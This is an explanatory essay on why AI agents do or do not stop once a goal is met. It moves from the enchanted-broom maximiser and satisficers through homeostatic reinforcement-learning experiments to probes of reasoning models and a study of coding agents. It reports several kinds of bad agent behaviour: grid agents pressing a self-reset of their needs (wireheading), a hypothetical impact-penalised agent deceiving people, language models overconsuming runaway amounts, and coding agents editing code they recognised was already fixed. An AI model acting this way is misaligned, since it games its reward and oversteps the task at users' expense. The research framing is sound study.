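In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gives examples of what the broom might still doubt when it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. If the broom has resources to spare, it will use them on these possibilities.

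Suppose an agent scores 1 for success and is 99% sure that it has succeeded. If it checked once more and repaired any fault it found, the probability of success would rise to 99.9%. This would add 0.999 − 0.99 = 0.009 to its expected score, so the check is worth making whenever the penalty for checking is less than 0.009.

This calculation depends on the agent being able to do something useful after a check, such as pouring another bucket or mending a leak. A check that could not change what the agent did next would make it more confident without making success more likely, so it would be worth nothing to an agent that cared only about the cauldron. Coding agents face a similar choice before they submit a patch, since they can test it again and fix any faults they find.

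### What could make the broom stop

The simplest reason for a reward-maximising agent to stop is a penalty for effort. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores 0, and the agent starts with a 1% risk of failure. If each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk, the first adds 0.009 to the expected score, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. If every check also lowers the score by 0.001, the agent makes one and stops. If the penalty is 0.0001, it makes two. All possible checks together would add no more than 0.01, so even a small penalty soon outweighs the gain from another check.

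A reward that shrinks with delay can also give the agent a reason to stop. If the agent is rewarded when it submits, and the reward shrinks by 1% with each step, submitting now is worth 0.99. Checking first raises the value to 0.999 before the reduction for delay, but it takes one step, so it is worth 0.99 × 0.999, or about 0.989, and the agent should submit at once. If the reward shrinks by only 0.1% per step, checking first is worth about 0.998, so the agent should check once and then submit.

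This reply works only if continuing lowers the agent's own reward. Mickey minds that his workshop is flooded, but the broom's score doesn't include the flood, and the broom has no other use for the water. An agent with several goals has more reason to stop, because time spent checking one job is time it can't spend on another. People who wonder whether they locked the front door usually check once and leave, because they also want to get to work.

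A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* objects that nobody would pay the electricity bill of such an indecisive maximiser. The owner may well stop the work by cutting off the power, but the agent would still have a reason to continue. The summary itself makes the more useful point that an agent has less to gain from building up resources first if it has a short time horizon or a goal that takes few resources to achieve.

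Designers could try penalising the agent for its side effects as well as its effort. Yudkowsky considers subtracting a measure of the agent's impact on the world from its score, and finds that the obvious measures create bad incentives. An agent told to cure cancer while changing as little else as possible might make sure the patient died anyway, to keep the death statistics unchanged. It might also try to make people think it had done nothing.

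Another reply is to give up maximising. The broom could accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95, carry it out and do no more. An agent that accepts any option that is good enough is called a satisficer. A broom that is 99% sure of success already meets this threshold, and a plan that would make it 99.9% sure is no more acceptable. Yudkowsky thinks this rule finally makes filling the cauldron a bounded task.

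Of the agents considered here, the satisficer is most like a sated animal, because it has no use for more of what it sought, even when more is available. But the 95% threshold is only a minimum. Flooding the workshop would also fill the cauldron with a probability above 95%, and the broom has no reason to choose a more modest plan if its rule treats all acceptable plans alike. Unlike an animal, which suffers when it overeats, the broom loses nothing by overdoing the job. Arbital also points out that even if the system's main goal were bounded, part of the system could remain open-ended, such as a process that tries to improve memory use as far as possible.

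Both replies assume that the agent follows an explicit rule for choosing plans, but a trained model may not have one. Yudkowsky expects advanced agents to act like maximisers because the alternative is wasteful. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose will keep paying to travel in a circle. He argues that an agent that avoids all such mistakes behaves as if it had a consistent utility function.

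This is a good reason to expect very capable agents to be consistent, but it doesn't show that they will never stop. An agent that always prefers filling a cauldron in one trip to filling it in fifty is consistent and has a utility function. The endless pouring comes from a particular utility function that counts the water but not the effort. The argument also doesn't show that today's models are consistent enough for it to apply to them.

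Soares gives a reason to doubt that training for a goal produces an agent with that goal. Natural selection favoured only genetic fitness, yet it produced people who care about love, beauty and good food, and who use birth control. He warns that a trained AI system could also end up with goals its developers never chose. The comparison is also mildly reassuring about stopping, because natural selection has no point at which an animal has enough descendants, yet it produced animals that stop eating when they are full.

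Soares observes that a program, unlike a person, can search forever for better actions without getting bored. A model might therefore keep working when its training reward favoured stopping, or it might stop when an ideal maximiser would have continued. If finishing early earns a reward of 5 and finishing late earns -90, training will strongly favour finishing early, but a model can learn to do so without representing the score or having it as a goal.

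## What happens when an artificial agent is given needs that can be sated?

Some researchers build artificial agents with explicit needs that rise over time and fall when the agent takes the right action. These agents are arguably a closer machine analogue of a sated animal than language models are. Most are small programs that move around simulated grids and use a few numbers to represent hunger or thirst.

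### Reward as relief

The mathematics comes from Keramati and Gutkin, who call the body's ideal state its set point and its distance from that state the drive, D. If H is the current internal state, the reward for a step is the drive before it minus the drive after it:

r<sub>t</sub> = D(H<sub>t</sub>) − D(H<sub>t+1</sub>)

Suppose an agent is four units of food short of its set point, each pellet supplies one unit, and the drive is the square of the shortfall. The drive starts at 16. The first pellet reduces it to 9, so the agent earns a reward of 7. The next three pellets earn 5, 3 and 1. A fifth would put the agent one unit over its set point, raising the drive from 0 to 1 and earning a reward of -1. The agent therefore has a reason to stop eating after the fourth pellet, which the boat-racing agent never had for hitting targets.

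The four useful pellets earn 16 in total, which is exactly the starting drive. The drive at the end of one step is the drive at the start of the next, so everything in between cancels:

(D<sub>0</sub> − D<sub>1</sub>) + (D<sub>1</sub> − D<sub>2</sub>) + … + (D<sub>T−1</sub> − D<sub>T</sub>) = D<sub>0</sub> − D<sub>T</sub>

The drive can't fall below zero, so the agent's total reward can never exceed the drive it started with. It gains nothing by getting hungry again to eat again, because it loses as much reward when hunger returns as it gets from the next meal.

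This sum does not discount later rewards, and Keramati and Gutkin show that discounting matters. Without it, an agent that nearly starves before eating gets the same total reward as one that eats at once, provided both start and finish in the same state. When later rewards are discounted, an agent gets the most reward by taking the shortest path to its set point.

Keramati and Gutkin tested their theory on a 1969 experiment in which thirsty animals pecked a key for water. Their simulated agent pecked faster as it learned what the key did, then slowed down as its water level approached the set point. The real animals didn't learn to peck for water that went straight into the stomach, although that water still counted towards when they stopped. Keramati and Gutkin propose that an animal estimates how much food or water will relieve its need from how it tastes and feels in the mouth. This estimate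 can be wrong, as when animals seek saccharin because it tastes as though it will reduce hunger, even though it has no calories.

### An agent that can reset its own needs

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents three needs and an easy way to relieve them all, to test whether an agent has little to gain by cheating when it can collect only a fixed amount of relief.

The agents learned two puzzles on a grid, seeing only a seven-by-seven patch of it at a time. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The reward is nearly 1 for solving a puzzle quickly, 0.1 for solving it just before the limit, and 0 for failing.

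The three needs were to explore, to grasp and to open. Each started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and rose a little with every step. Seeing a view for the first time in that episode lowered the need to explore by 0.1. Picking up the key could reduce the need to grasp to zero, and opening the door could do the same for the need to open. The drive was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5², or 0.75. The agent's total reward was its relief plus its reward for the puzzle.

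These needs are very different from hunger. In *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, Keramati and Gutkin advised caution about extending their theory to rewards such as money or novelty, which no known bodily system regulates.

The grid software includes an action called "done", which normally has no effect in these puzzles. In some runs, Metoyer made it reset all three needs to zero. An agent that took this action on the first step immediately received a reward of 0.75 without doing any of the puzzle. Tampering with one's own reward in this way is called wireheading.

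Agents learned to solve DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs with the reset available, and in 71 of 80 runs without it, using the same random seeds. They learned to solve KeyCorridor in none of 20 runs with the reset and in all 20 without it. All the agents trained for two million steps with PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

### Why the reward did not favour failure

An agent that never solves the puzzle can earn at most 0.75, however often it presses the reset. An agent that presses it once and then solves DoorKey in 17 steps, a typical length for the shortest solution, gets 0.75 for the press and about 0.98 for the puzzle. With the slower of the two growth rates Metoyer used for the needs in these runs, it loses at most about 0.03 as they build up again. Its total before discounting is about 1.69, more than twice the most it could earn without solving the puzzle.

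After the experiments, Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each puzzle. Wherever agents had trained with the reset, the best solution found was to press it once or twice and then solve the puzzle, which earned at least 1.46 after discounting.

The agents that failed had learned very little. They chose actions almost at random and usually wandered until time was nearly up. They got the key in 73–92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14–17%. Even so, their needs stayed low, and they collected 93–96% of the maximum possible relief.

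"Wireheading" may be too strong a word. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press the reset on about 14% of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6–10% of steps at the slower growth rate and 19–27% at the faster one. Metoyer says the algorithm failed to learn the puzzle, which is a safer conclusion than that it learned to tamper.

Metoyer suggests an explanation but has not tested it. A random agent would press the reset about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, often enough to keep its needs low, so it would already get most of the available relief. Reward for reaching the goal is rare at first, and the frequent small amounts of relief may obscure it. The training records fit this account. In 79 of 80 runs the agent reached the goal at least once, usually early in training, but few agents learned to do it reliably.

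Charging for each press changed the outcome. These are the results for DoorKey at the slower growth rate:

| Cost of each press | Runs that solved the puzzle | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |
| No reset available | 20 of 20 | 0% |

When each press carries a penalty of 0.1, most presses result in a net loss of reward. For example, sixteen steps after a reset, each need has grown to at most 0.1, so another press relieves at most 0.03. The agents still learned more slowly than those without a reset, and in 7 of the 20 runs they kept pressing at least once per episode on average.

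Metoyer wrongly predicted that the 0.1 charge would fail, with only 3 of 20 runs solving the puzzle. Of the 94 predictions and tests Metoyer registered in advance, 32 missed and two could not be settled. Grouped by subject, the 94 make up 23 hypotheses, and the results did not support nine of them. The results did support the prediction that the reset would displace the puzzle.

Metoyer also expected needs that grow back, the feature that most resembles hunger, to speed the agents up, but this hypothesis failed too. Agents with such needs first solved DoorKey after a median of about 312,000 training steps, compared with about 283,000 for agents whose needs never grew back. The needs did help when the agents couldn't reset them, raising successful runs from 11 of 20 with the puzzle reward alone to 20 of 20. But they seem to have helped by rewarding the agent for picking up the key and opening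 the door, which any one-time bonus could do.

Agents sometimes misused their needs even without the reset. When the needs grew quickly, many agents in DoorKey learned to pick up and drop the key repeatedly. This relieved the need to grasp, but the other two needs rose almost to their maximum, so the agents lost reward overall. When Metoyer replaced relief with a fixed bonus for each event, agents picked up the key about 297 times per episode and earned a reward of about 77, roughly a hundred times the cap on relief. The cap removes most of the incentive to repeat an action forever, but it doesn't guarantee that a learning algorithm will learn the better behavior.

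### From grids to language models

Metoyer's result disproves the general claim that a capped reward is safe from this kind of failure, since one clear counterexample is enough, even on a small grid. The result is much weaker evidence of how often the failure would occur elsewhere, because Metoyer used two puzzles and one learning algorithm, with almost the same settings throughout.

The proposed explanation also depends on an agent that starts out acting at random and has only seven actions, one of which is the reset. A language model has already learned a lot from text before it begins reinforcement learning. It would rarely find a way to tamper with its reward by chance, but unlike the grid agents, it might work one out.

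The closest parallel would be a model rewarded partly for declaring itself satisfied with its work. Metoyer speculates that this reward could compete with a rarer reward for real success, because a common way of training language models also scales rewards relative to one another within a group of attempts. The grid experiments don't test this.

### Goals that can be overdone

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, argues in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (2024) for designing AI systems with homeostatic goals. These goals have a healthy range, so too much counts against the agent as well as too little. This gives the agent less to gain from extreme actions. The agent should also have several goals at once, so that plenty of food can't make up for a lack of water.

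A homeostatic goal improves on a capped score. The broom in the cauldron example had a capped score and lost nothing by pouring too much water, whereas under a homeostatic goal an overfull cauldron would count as a failure. However, the penalty applies to excess water, not to excess effort. A broom that was unsure of the exact level could still devote enormous resources to measuring and correcting it, unless doing so would harm another of its goals.

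Pihlakas built a set of grid tasks to test how well agents handle needs that can be sated. In one task, the agent simply collects food. DQN, a standard learning algorithm, scored about 19.9 on changing layouts, the language model GPT-4o mini scored 19.95, and a program with handwritten rules scored 19.90. In another task, the agent lost points for having too much or too little food in its body. The handwritten program scored 8.20 and a random agent scored -90.75. DQN and two other learning algorithms scored between about -91 and -92, and GPT-4o mini scored -92.75.

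Systems that were nearly perfect at getting food did no better than chance at regulating how much they ate. The rules show that the task was possible. But the averages combine the penalties for overeating and undereating, so they don't show that the agents failed because they couldn't stop eating. GPT-4o mini was also tested only once per task because of cost.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the grid and gave language models the numbers directly. At each of 100 steps, GPT-4o mini or Claude 3.5 Haiku read the current level of a need and its target, and chose how much to consume. The level also rose and fell at random. When it was too high, the right choice was to consume nothing and wait.

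Both models mostly succeeded at managing a single need. With two needs, both sometimes let one climb far above its target of 100. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both needs close to their targets for about 40 steps, then began consuming too much for the second, which finished 227 above its target. In another run, the model consumed 15 units at step 31, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and was still increasing the amount near the end, when it consumed 325 units in a single step. The second need finished 10,978 above its target.

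Each step's feedback showed the models when a need was moving away from its target, because the reward fell. The models also had plenty of room left in their context. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, report that some runs stayed on target throughout, but a model that had gone wrong usually did not recover. They chose to publish examples of failure instead of overall scores, so we know these failures can happen but not how often.

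They suggest several explanations, including that the models may fall back on maximising when a task becomes confusing, or may start copying their own recent actions. The published runs give some support to copying. A model can easily continue a sequence such as 15, 20, 25, 30 without wanting anything. In the run that ended 227 above target, the model's consumption of the second resource also counted down from 10 units to 3 over eight steps, while the level was still more than 200 too high. This gradual decline doesn't fit maximising or satiation, since a maximiser would have had no reason to cut back and a sated animal would have stopped at once.

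Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than those of late 2026, so newer models may well pass these tests. The needs were also only numbers in a prompt, so the experiment tested whether a model could manage a need described to it, as a nurse might manage a patient's blood sugar, and not whether the model had a need of its own.

### Which is closer to a sated animal?

The homeostatic agent has three things that finishing a task doesn't give a language model: an internal variable that tracks its need, a reward that shrinks as the need falls, and a loss of reward if it overshoots its set point. Its needs can also return. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) point out that Keramati and Gutkin's original model lacked returning needs, so an agent could reach its set point once and then do nothing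 forever. They let the internal state drift on its own, which means their agent has to keep meeting its needs and rest when it gets tired.

For these reasons, the homeostatic agent is a closer analogue of hunger and its relief than a language model is. But a language model can take on a new goal from a one-sentence request, whereas the needs of Metoyer's agents were fixed in advance. A language model can also end its own work, while Metoyer's agents could end an episode early only by solving the puzzle. Even with their needs close to zero, they kept moving around the grid until time ran out.

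## How does a language model learn to stop?

A language model stops when it produces an end token, which it does when training has made that token likely at that point in the text. It doesn't compare plans by an explicit rule, as the enchanted broom does.

### The end token

At each position in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary includes an end token, which the model scores the same way it scores a comma or the word "the". *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical description of these systems, treats the response as essentially complete once the end token appears.

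If the software always picks the token with the highest score, the text ends as soon as the end token beats every rival. *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (2026) writes this as a margin, where z is a token's score at step t:

m<sub>t</sub> = z<sub>t,end</sub> − max<sub>v≠end</sub> z<sub>t,v</sub>

The network stops writing when the margin rises above zero. The paper studies small networks that have to copy a sequence a stated number of times. Changing that number changes when the margin crosses zero, even though the stored sequence is the same. A network can therefore learn to stop when it has carried out an instruction, not just when its output reaches the usual length.

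Chatbots usually pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so even a small chance of ending adds up. If the end token has a 5% chance at the end of each paragraph, the text has a 40% chance of ending within ten paragraphs.

The model learns these probabilities in stages. In pretraining, it predicts the next token in a large collection of documents, each finishing with an end token. Training raises the end token's probability in contexts where a document did finish and lowers it everywhere else. Developers then train the model on example conversations, where a similar marker follows each assistant reply. From these it can learn that the answer to a simple question ends after a sentence or two, and that a coding job ends with a short summary. Reinforcement learning later adjusts the same probabilities according to reward.

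A model could learn when to stop without representing a goal. In most examples, the text ends when the answer is complete, but it also ends at a typical length and in a typical format, and a model could use any of these to predict the ending. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) compared networks trained with and without an end token. The researchers made both kinds keep writing up to the correct length, so neither could fail by stopping too soon. The networks trained with an end token still did worse than the others on sequences longer than those in training, and their internal activity tracked the length of the text so far.

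*The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) notes that translation models can give short outputs too much probability and stop early, while models trained on long image captions can keep writing after they have described everything relevant.

The examples may also teach a model to stop on a wrong answer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reason at length using 1,000 worked solutions by another model. Their grader marked 53.6% of those solutions correct, but all of them showed the model where to stop.

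### Who ends an agent's run?

In an agent, the end token closes only one message, and the harness determines what happens next. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed how 17 agent frameworks handle this. OpenAI's software development kit and coding agent both stop when the model replies without calling a tool, while other frameworks give the model a tool for declaring that it has finished. Caps on turns or spending serve as a backstop, but according to the survey, reaching a cap is not evidence that the task is complete.

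Some agents get to decide when to stop more often than others. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tests agents that write code to control a robot and must call "done" when they finish or get stuck. It reports that an agent using the model Astra called "done" in 72 of 75 attempts, while two set-ups using Claude Opus did so in 63 and 54. A budget limit can end an attempt before the agent calls "done", so we can't tell from a run that hits the limit whether the agent thought it had finished.

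Most research on what happens inside a model as it stops concerns reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. A special end-of-thinking token marks the end of the reasoning, and an ordinary end token marks the end of the answer. The experiments mostly use math problems, because the answers are easy to check. Most also use open models that are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

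### Reading correctness from inside a model

A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activity. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used probes to look for signs that a model's current answer was correct. They collected the written reasoning of six models and cut it into chunks, each containing an intermediate answer. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, marked each answer right or wrong. They then trained the probes to predict the mark from the activity in the reasoning model's last layer at the end of the chunk.

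A probe's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Most probes scored above 0.7, and the one for a 32-billion-parameter model exceeded 0.9 on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The probes' confidence was usually within about 10 percentage points of the true success rate.

Zhang and colleagues then used a probe to stop an 8-billion-parameter model as soon as the probe was confident enough in an answer:

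| Rule for stopping | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Let the model finish | 88.6% | None |
| Stop at 90% confidence | 88.6% | 19% |
| Stop at 85% confidence | 88.2% | About 24% |

Stopping after a fixed number of answers was less accurate than using the probe to decide when to stop, given the same number of tokens. At one token count, it scored about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for the probe. The model's internal activity therefore contained information that could have been used to decide when to stop, but the model kept generating.

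The savings can be larger on other kinds of question. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) stopped a model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, once a probe was 95% confident of the answer. This kept 97% of the model's original performance and saved 68% of the tokens. In one example, the probe was very confident of the final answer from the first step, while the model was still writing that it needed to recall a term.

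These results don't establish that a model has a general internal signal of correctness. A probe that Zhang and colleagues trained on grade-school math scored 0.82 on similar problems but only 0.56 on logic puzzles, so it may have relied on features specific to math solutions. They also found that probes worked much less well on a comparable model that hadn't been trained in long reasoning, which suggests that this training makes correctness easier for a probe to detect.

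Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) raise further objections in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*. Zhang and colleagues left unfinished attempts out of parts of their analysis and allowed at most 10,000 tokens per problem when testing early stopping. When Nwadike and colleagues ran a similar model on AIME 2025, 56.7% of its attempts exceeded that limit. The math problems were also public before the models were trained, so a probe might partly detect answers the model had memorized.

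To rule out memorized answers, the researchers trained a tiny model from scratch on a puzzle that involves combining six numbers to reach a target, with the option to undo bad moves. Probes of the model's internal activity predicted whether its final answer would be right, with an AUC of about 0.94 by the end of its working. The researchers then artificially strengthened the internal patterns associated with correctness, but this didn't reliably improve the answers. In one test on 256 puzzles, it corrected five answers and spoiled four. In another, it corrected three and spoiled seven.

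### Signals that the end is near

*Overclocking LLM Reasoning* (Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf, 2025) looked for signs in a model's activity of how far it is through its reasoning. The study labelled each token by its position in the reasoning, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and found a direction in the activity that predicted the label. The predicted position often dropped when the model began to check its answer by another method.

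They then pushed the activity along this direction as the model wrote, which shortened its working. On a problem about seating eight people around a table, the original model was still writing after 2,048 tokens, while the altered one reached the right answer in 806. With a limit of 512 tokens, the strongest push raised a 32-billion-parameter model's correct answers on a set of math problems from 36 to 100. With a limit of 2,048, its correct answers rose only from 278 to 284, and a smaller model's fell from 112 to 102. Much of the benefit seems to come from finishing before the limit.

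So changing this signal does change when the model stops. But the researchers altered the last layer, just before the model chooses its next token, so they may have made concluding words more likely without changing any estimate of progress the model relies on. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adds that such probes may partly detect the token's position and the expected length of the reasoning. Its own probes placed a token in the correct tenth of the reasoning about 29% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

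In *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*, Rufail, Huang and colleagues found a pattern of activity that makes one full turn as a model works through a problem. Disabling the components most responsible for the pattern made the output significantly longer, and changing the speed of the turn also changed the output's length. When they replaced the pattern with an artificial one that turned at constant speed, the model's reasoning collapsed. They infer that the pattern carries information about the numbers in the problem as well as the model's progress.

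*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest comparison between finishing and being right. It studies three versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, one only pretrained, one trained to follow instructions and one trained to reason. A probe could recognize the activity just before the final answer in all three, so the signal was already present after pretraining. Training in reasoning made it readable from the earliest layer.

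Pushing the instruction-trained model's activity toward this state shortened its reasoning, and pushing it away lengthened the reasoning. Moderate pushes changed accuracy by only about one percentage point, while strong ones sent the model into repetitive loops. A probe trained on grade-school math detected that an answer was coming almost perfectly on harder math and on MMLU. A separate probe for whether the answer would be correct reached an AUC of 0.87 on the original problems, but only 0.73 on harder math and 0.64 on MMLU. The signal that an answer is coming generalizes much better than the signal that it is correct, and Sun and colleagues showed they could use the first signal to control when the model stops.

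Neither signal is much like satisfaction. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) describes two closer matches, which the researchers call value neurons and dopamine neurons. Value neurons predict whether the model will eventually answer correctly, and dopamine neurons respond when its chance of success changes unexpectedly. Silencing the top 1% of value neurons in a single early layer cut accuracy on math problems from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, while silencing random neurons made almost no difference. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and they measured how silencing neurons affected accuracy, not when the model stopped.

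The names also overstate the similarity to appetite. The value these neurons predict is highest when success is almost certain, so it should be near its peak when a model has solved the problem, whereas a sated animal's desire for food is at its lowest. For value to work like satiation, the model would need to compare it with the value of carrying on, and stop when further work would add nothing.

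### Making a model think for longer

Researchers can also keep a model reasoning when it would otherwise stop. Muennighoff and colleagues blocked the end-of-thinking token and added the word "Wait" to the model's reasoning. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to answer. After "Wait" was added, it reread the word and counted three.

This raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50% to about 57%, which is only two more correct answers out of 30. Accuracy rose from 56.6% to 59.6% on graduate-level science questions and hardly changed on easier math. The gains flattened by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the token too often could make the model repeat itself in a loop.

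Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, extended the model's thinking for much longer. In one setting, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average reasoning length grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% by 15,980 tokens. They suggest that extra thinking makes the model's answers more varied, and that some variety helps when the model has settled on a wrong answer, but too much leads it away from answers that were already right. They got better results by using the same number of tokens for several separate attempts and taking the most common answer.

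The effect of "Wait" also depends on the model and the problem. Sun and colleagues inserted "Wait, let me double check" before every answer from the instruction-trained model, and its accuracy on grade-school math fell by 30.5 percentage points. When they inserted it only where a probe predicted a mistake, accuracy fell by less than one point. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) trained a special token to replace "Wait". The token improved accuracy further where "Wait" already helped, but gave no significant benefit elsewhere.

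More food helps an animal whose meal ended too soon, but may harm one that is already full. Similarly, forcing a model to keep thinking can help if it stopped too soon and hurt if it had already thought enough, but this doesn't show that the model can tell the two cases apart.

### Thinking past the answer

Reasoning models often continue after finding the answer even when nothing forces them to, which researchers call overthinking. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five models wrote 41–52% of their working after first reaching the answer they would eventually give. *DyCon* (2026) used another model to find where the correct answer first appeared. For QwQ-32B, the median was about a third of the way through the working. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) reports that models use 5–20 times more computation than they need on simple tasks with no gain in accuracy, mainly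 because they check too much and explore too many alternatives.

Some of this extra work may be sensible, because the model doesn't have the researcher's answer key and a second check might catch an error. Stronger evidence of a failure to stop is that models continue even when a probe of their internal activity indicates that the answer is very probably correct.

It is less clear how much accuracy models lose by continuing. Caldarella and Talon (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, report that stopping a model at the first point where it would answer correctly improves accuracy by up to 21%. No model could follow that rule, because it requires the answer key. The rule also credits the model with any correct answer it happens to reach before ending on a wrong one.

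*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) found much smaller losses. The study compared stopping with continuing at all 379 points where a small model held a correct answer, regardless of what it did next. Continuing reduced the chance of a correct final answer by 3.6 percentage points on average, and a few problems accounted for most of the loss. An ideal stopping rule would have improved accuracy by at most 1.8 points for this model and 2.5 for a larger one.

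They also explain why accuracy can appear to fall as models think for longer. Models finish easy problems early, so the attempts still running later are mostly at difficult problems. On average, the six models they tested kept or improved their answers in attempts that were still running. These models were left to stop by themselves, so the result doesn't contradict the decline that Ghosal and colleagues saw when they repeatedly prevented models from stopping.

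### Making a model stop early

Inserting the end-of-thinking token doesn't always stop a model from reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, tested two methods that insert the token once a model's answer seems confident or consistent. Some models kept reasoning in the space meant for the answer, then produced an end-of-thinking token of their own. This happened on average in 23–34% of cases for QwQ-32B and 16–28% for another model, but in fewer than 3% for two others.

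In the setting where Koh and colleagues compared different kinds of ending, the model never kept thinking after an end-of-thinking token it had produced itself. When they cut its thinking short by inserting the token, it sometimes continued, rather like an animal that goes on looking for food after someone has taken its bowl away. This became more common the more of the working they cut off, reaching about 40% when they removed nearly all of it. The longer the model would have gone on thinking, the longer it tended to continue after the inserted token.

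The researchers then made the model pay more attention to the inserted token. On one set of 500 math problems, 99 attempts had continued past the token, and the change stopped most of them there. Accuracy on those 99 fell from 91.9% to 79.8%, so at least some of the extra reasoning had been useful. Accuracy on the other 401 rose from 86.3% to 89.5%, which left the overall score almost unchanged. The token helps cause the switch from thinking to answering, but a model can be made to switch before it has finished the problem.

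### When does a "done" signal cause the stop?

A model can stop because its goal is met only if its internal activity depends on whether the goal is met. If it didn't, the model would be equally likely to stop in both cases. A model that stops for this reason must therefore have an internal "done" signal that someone could in principle read, although a simple probe might miss it.

A probe can show that a model contains information about whether it has succeeded, but not that the model uses this information to decide when to stop. The model may instead be relying on the length of its working or on a phrase such as "the final answer is".

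Some evidence suggests that the connection between solving a problem and stopping is weak. *SyncThink* (2026) tracked how highly a model ranked the end-of-thinking token among all the tokens it could write next. The token stayed around thousandth place for a long stretch after the model had effectively solved the problem.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, argue that models know when to stop, but that the usual way of choosing tokens hides this. They had a model develop several lines of reasoning at once and kept those it gave the highest average probability. On 100 math problems, this raised accuracy from 84% to 92% and cut the average response from 3,419 tokens to 2,609. When the end-of-thinking token appeared in these lines of reasoning, it tended to be the model's top choice. These results show that the model could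 produce good, short solutions. However, average probability measures how predictable the text is to the model, so the model may end these solutions confidently because they are familiar, whether or not it represents the problem as solved.

A model can also settle on a wrong answer. *Prune to Probe* (2026) briefly disturbs a model's activity to test how stable its decision is, and stops the reasoning if the decision holds. The method saved computation without spoiling answers that would have been correct, but the paper warns against using it to verify correctness. A model that stopped on this signal would stop once its decision was stable, even if the decision was wrong.

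A direct test would change the signal for correctness while keeping the length, format and wording of the text the same. If strengthening the signal after a wrong answer made the model stop, and weakening it after a right answer made the model keep checking, that would show that the signal helps cause stopping. The experiments described here come close to this test. Eisenstadt and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues, changed when models stopped, but they did so by altering signals of progress or of an approaching answer. Nwadike and colleagues altered a signal of correctness, but they were looking for better answers, and a stronger signal might well make a model stop even if it didn't improve the answer. Their interventions changed the length of the model's working, but not in any consistent way.

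## Do models stop because the goal is met?

On ordinary tasks, success occurs together with the usual signs that a task is ending. Researchers have separated the two by asking agents to fix bugs that someone had already fixed, and by giving them tasks so long that many stop partway.

### Bugs that someone has already fixed

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) took 200 real bug reports from open-source Python projects and applied the developers' own fix for each bug. They then gave an agent the original report as though the bug were still there. Reports of already-fixed bugs also occur in real projects, where duplicates can make up as much as 49% of all bug reports. The right response was to leave the code alone, so any change other than adding tests, comments or documentation counted as a failure.

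Conditions favoured the agents. They could run the project's tests, and the latest entry in its change history was the fix itself. Even so, the five models, running in four harnesses, made unnecessary changes in 35–65% of cases. How often they held back depended heavily on the wording of the request:

| Instruction to the agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone | GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone |
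|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it, or report that it is absent and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

To find out why Sonnet 4.6 edited code when the bug was already gone, the researchers had another model label its actions in each run from its tool calls and their results. When given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 edited the code in 70 of 200 runs. In about 52 of those, it never acknowledged that the bug was gone, so most of the needless edits seem to have happened because it didn't find that out. Sonnet 4.6 checked the change history in 63.8% of the runs that ended correctly, compared with 31.4% of the others. It tried to reproduce the bug before editing in 49.2% of the correct runs and 30.0% of the others.

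In the other 18 or so runs, Sonnet 4.6 recognized that the bug was fixed and edited the code anyway. This happened more often, in at least 28 runs, when the instruction was to reproduce the bug and then fix it. Sonnet 4.6 recognized the fix in 159 of those runs but left the code alone in only 131. With permission to change nothing, it recognized the fix only slightly more often, in 162 runs, but left the code alone in 161.

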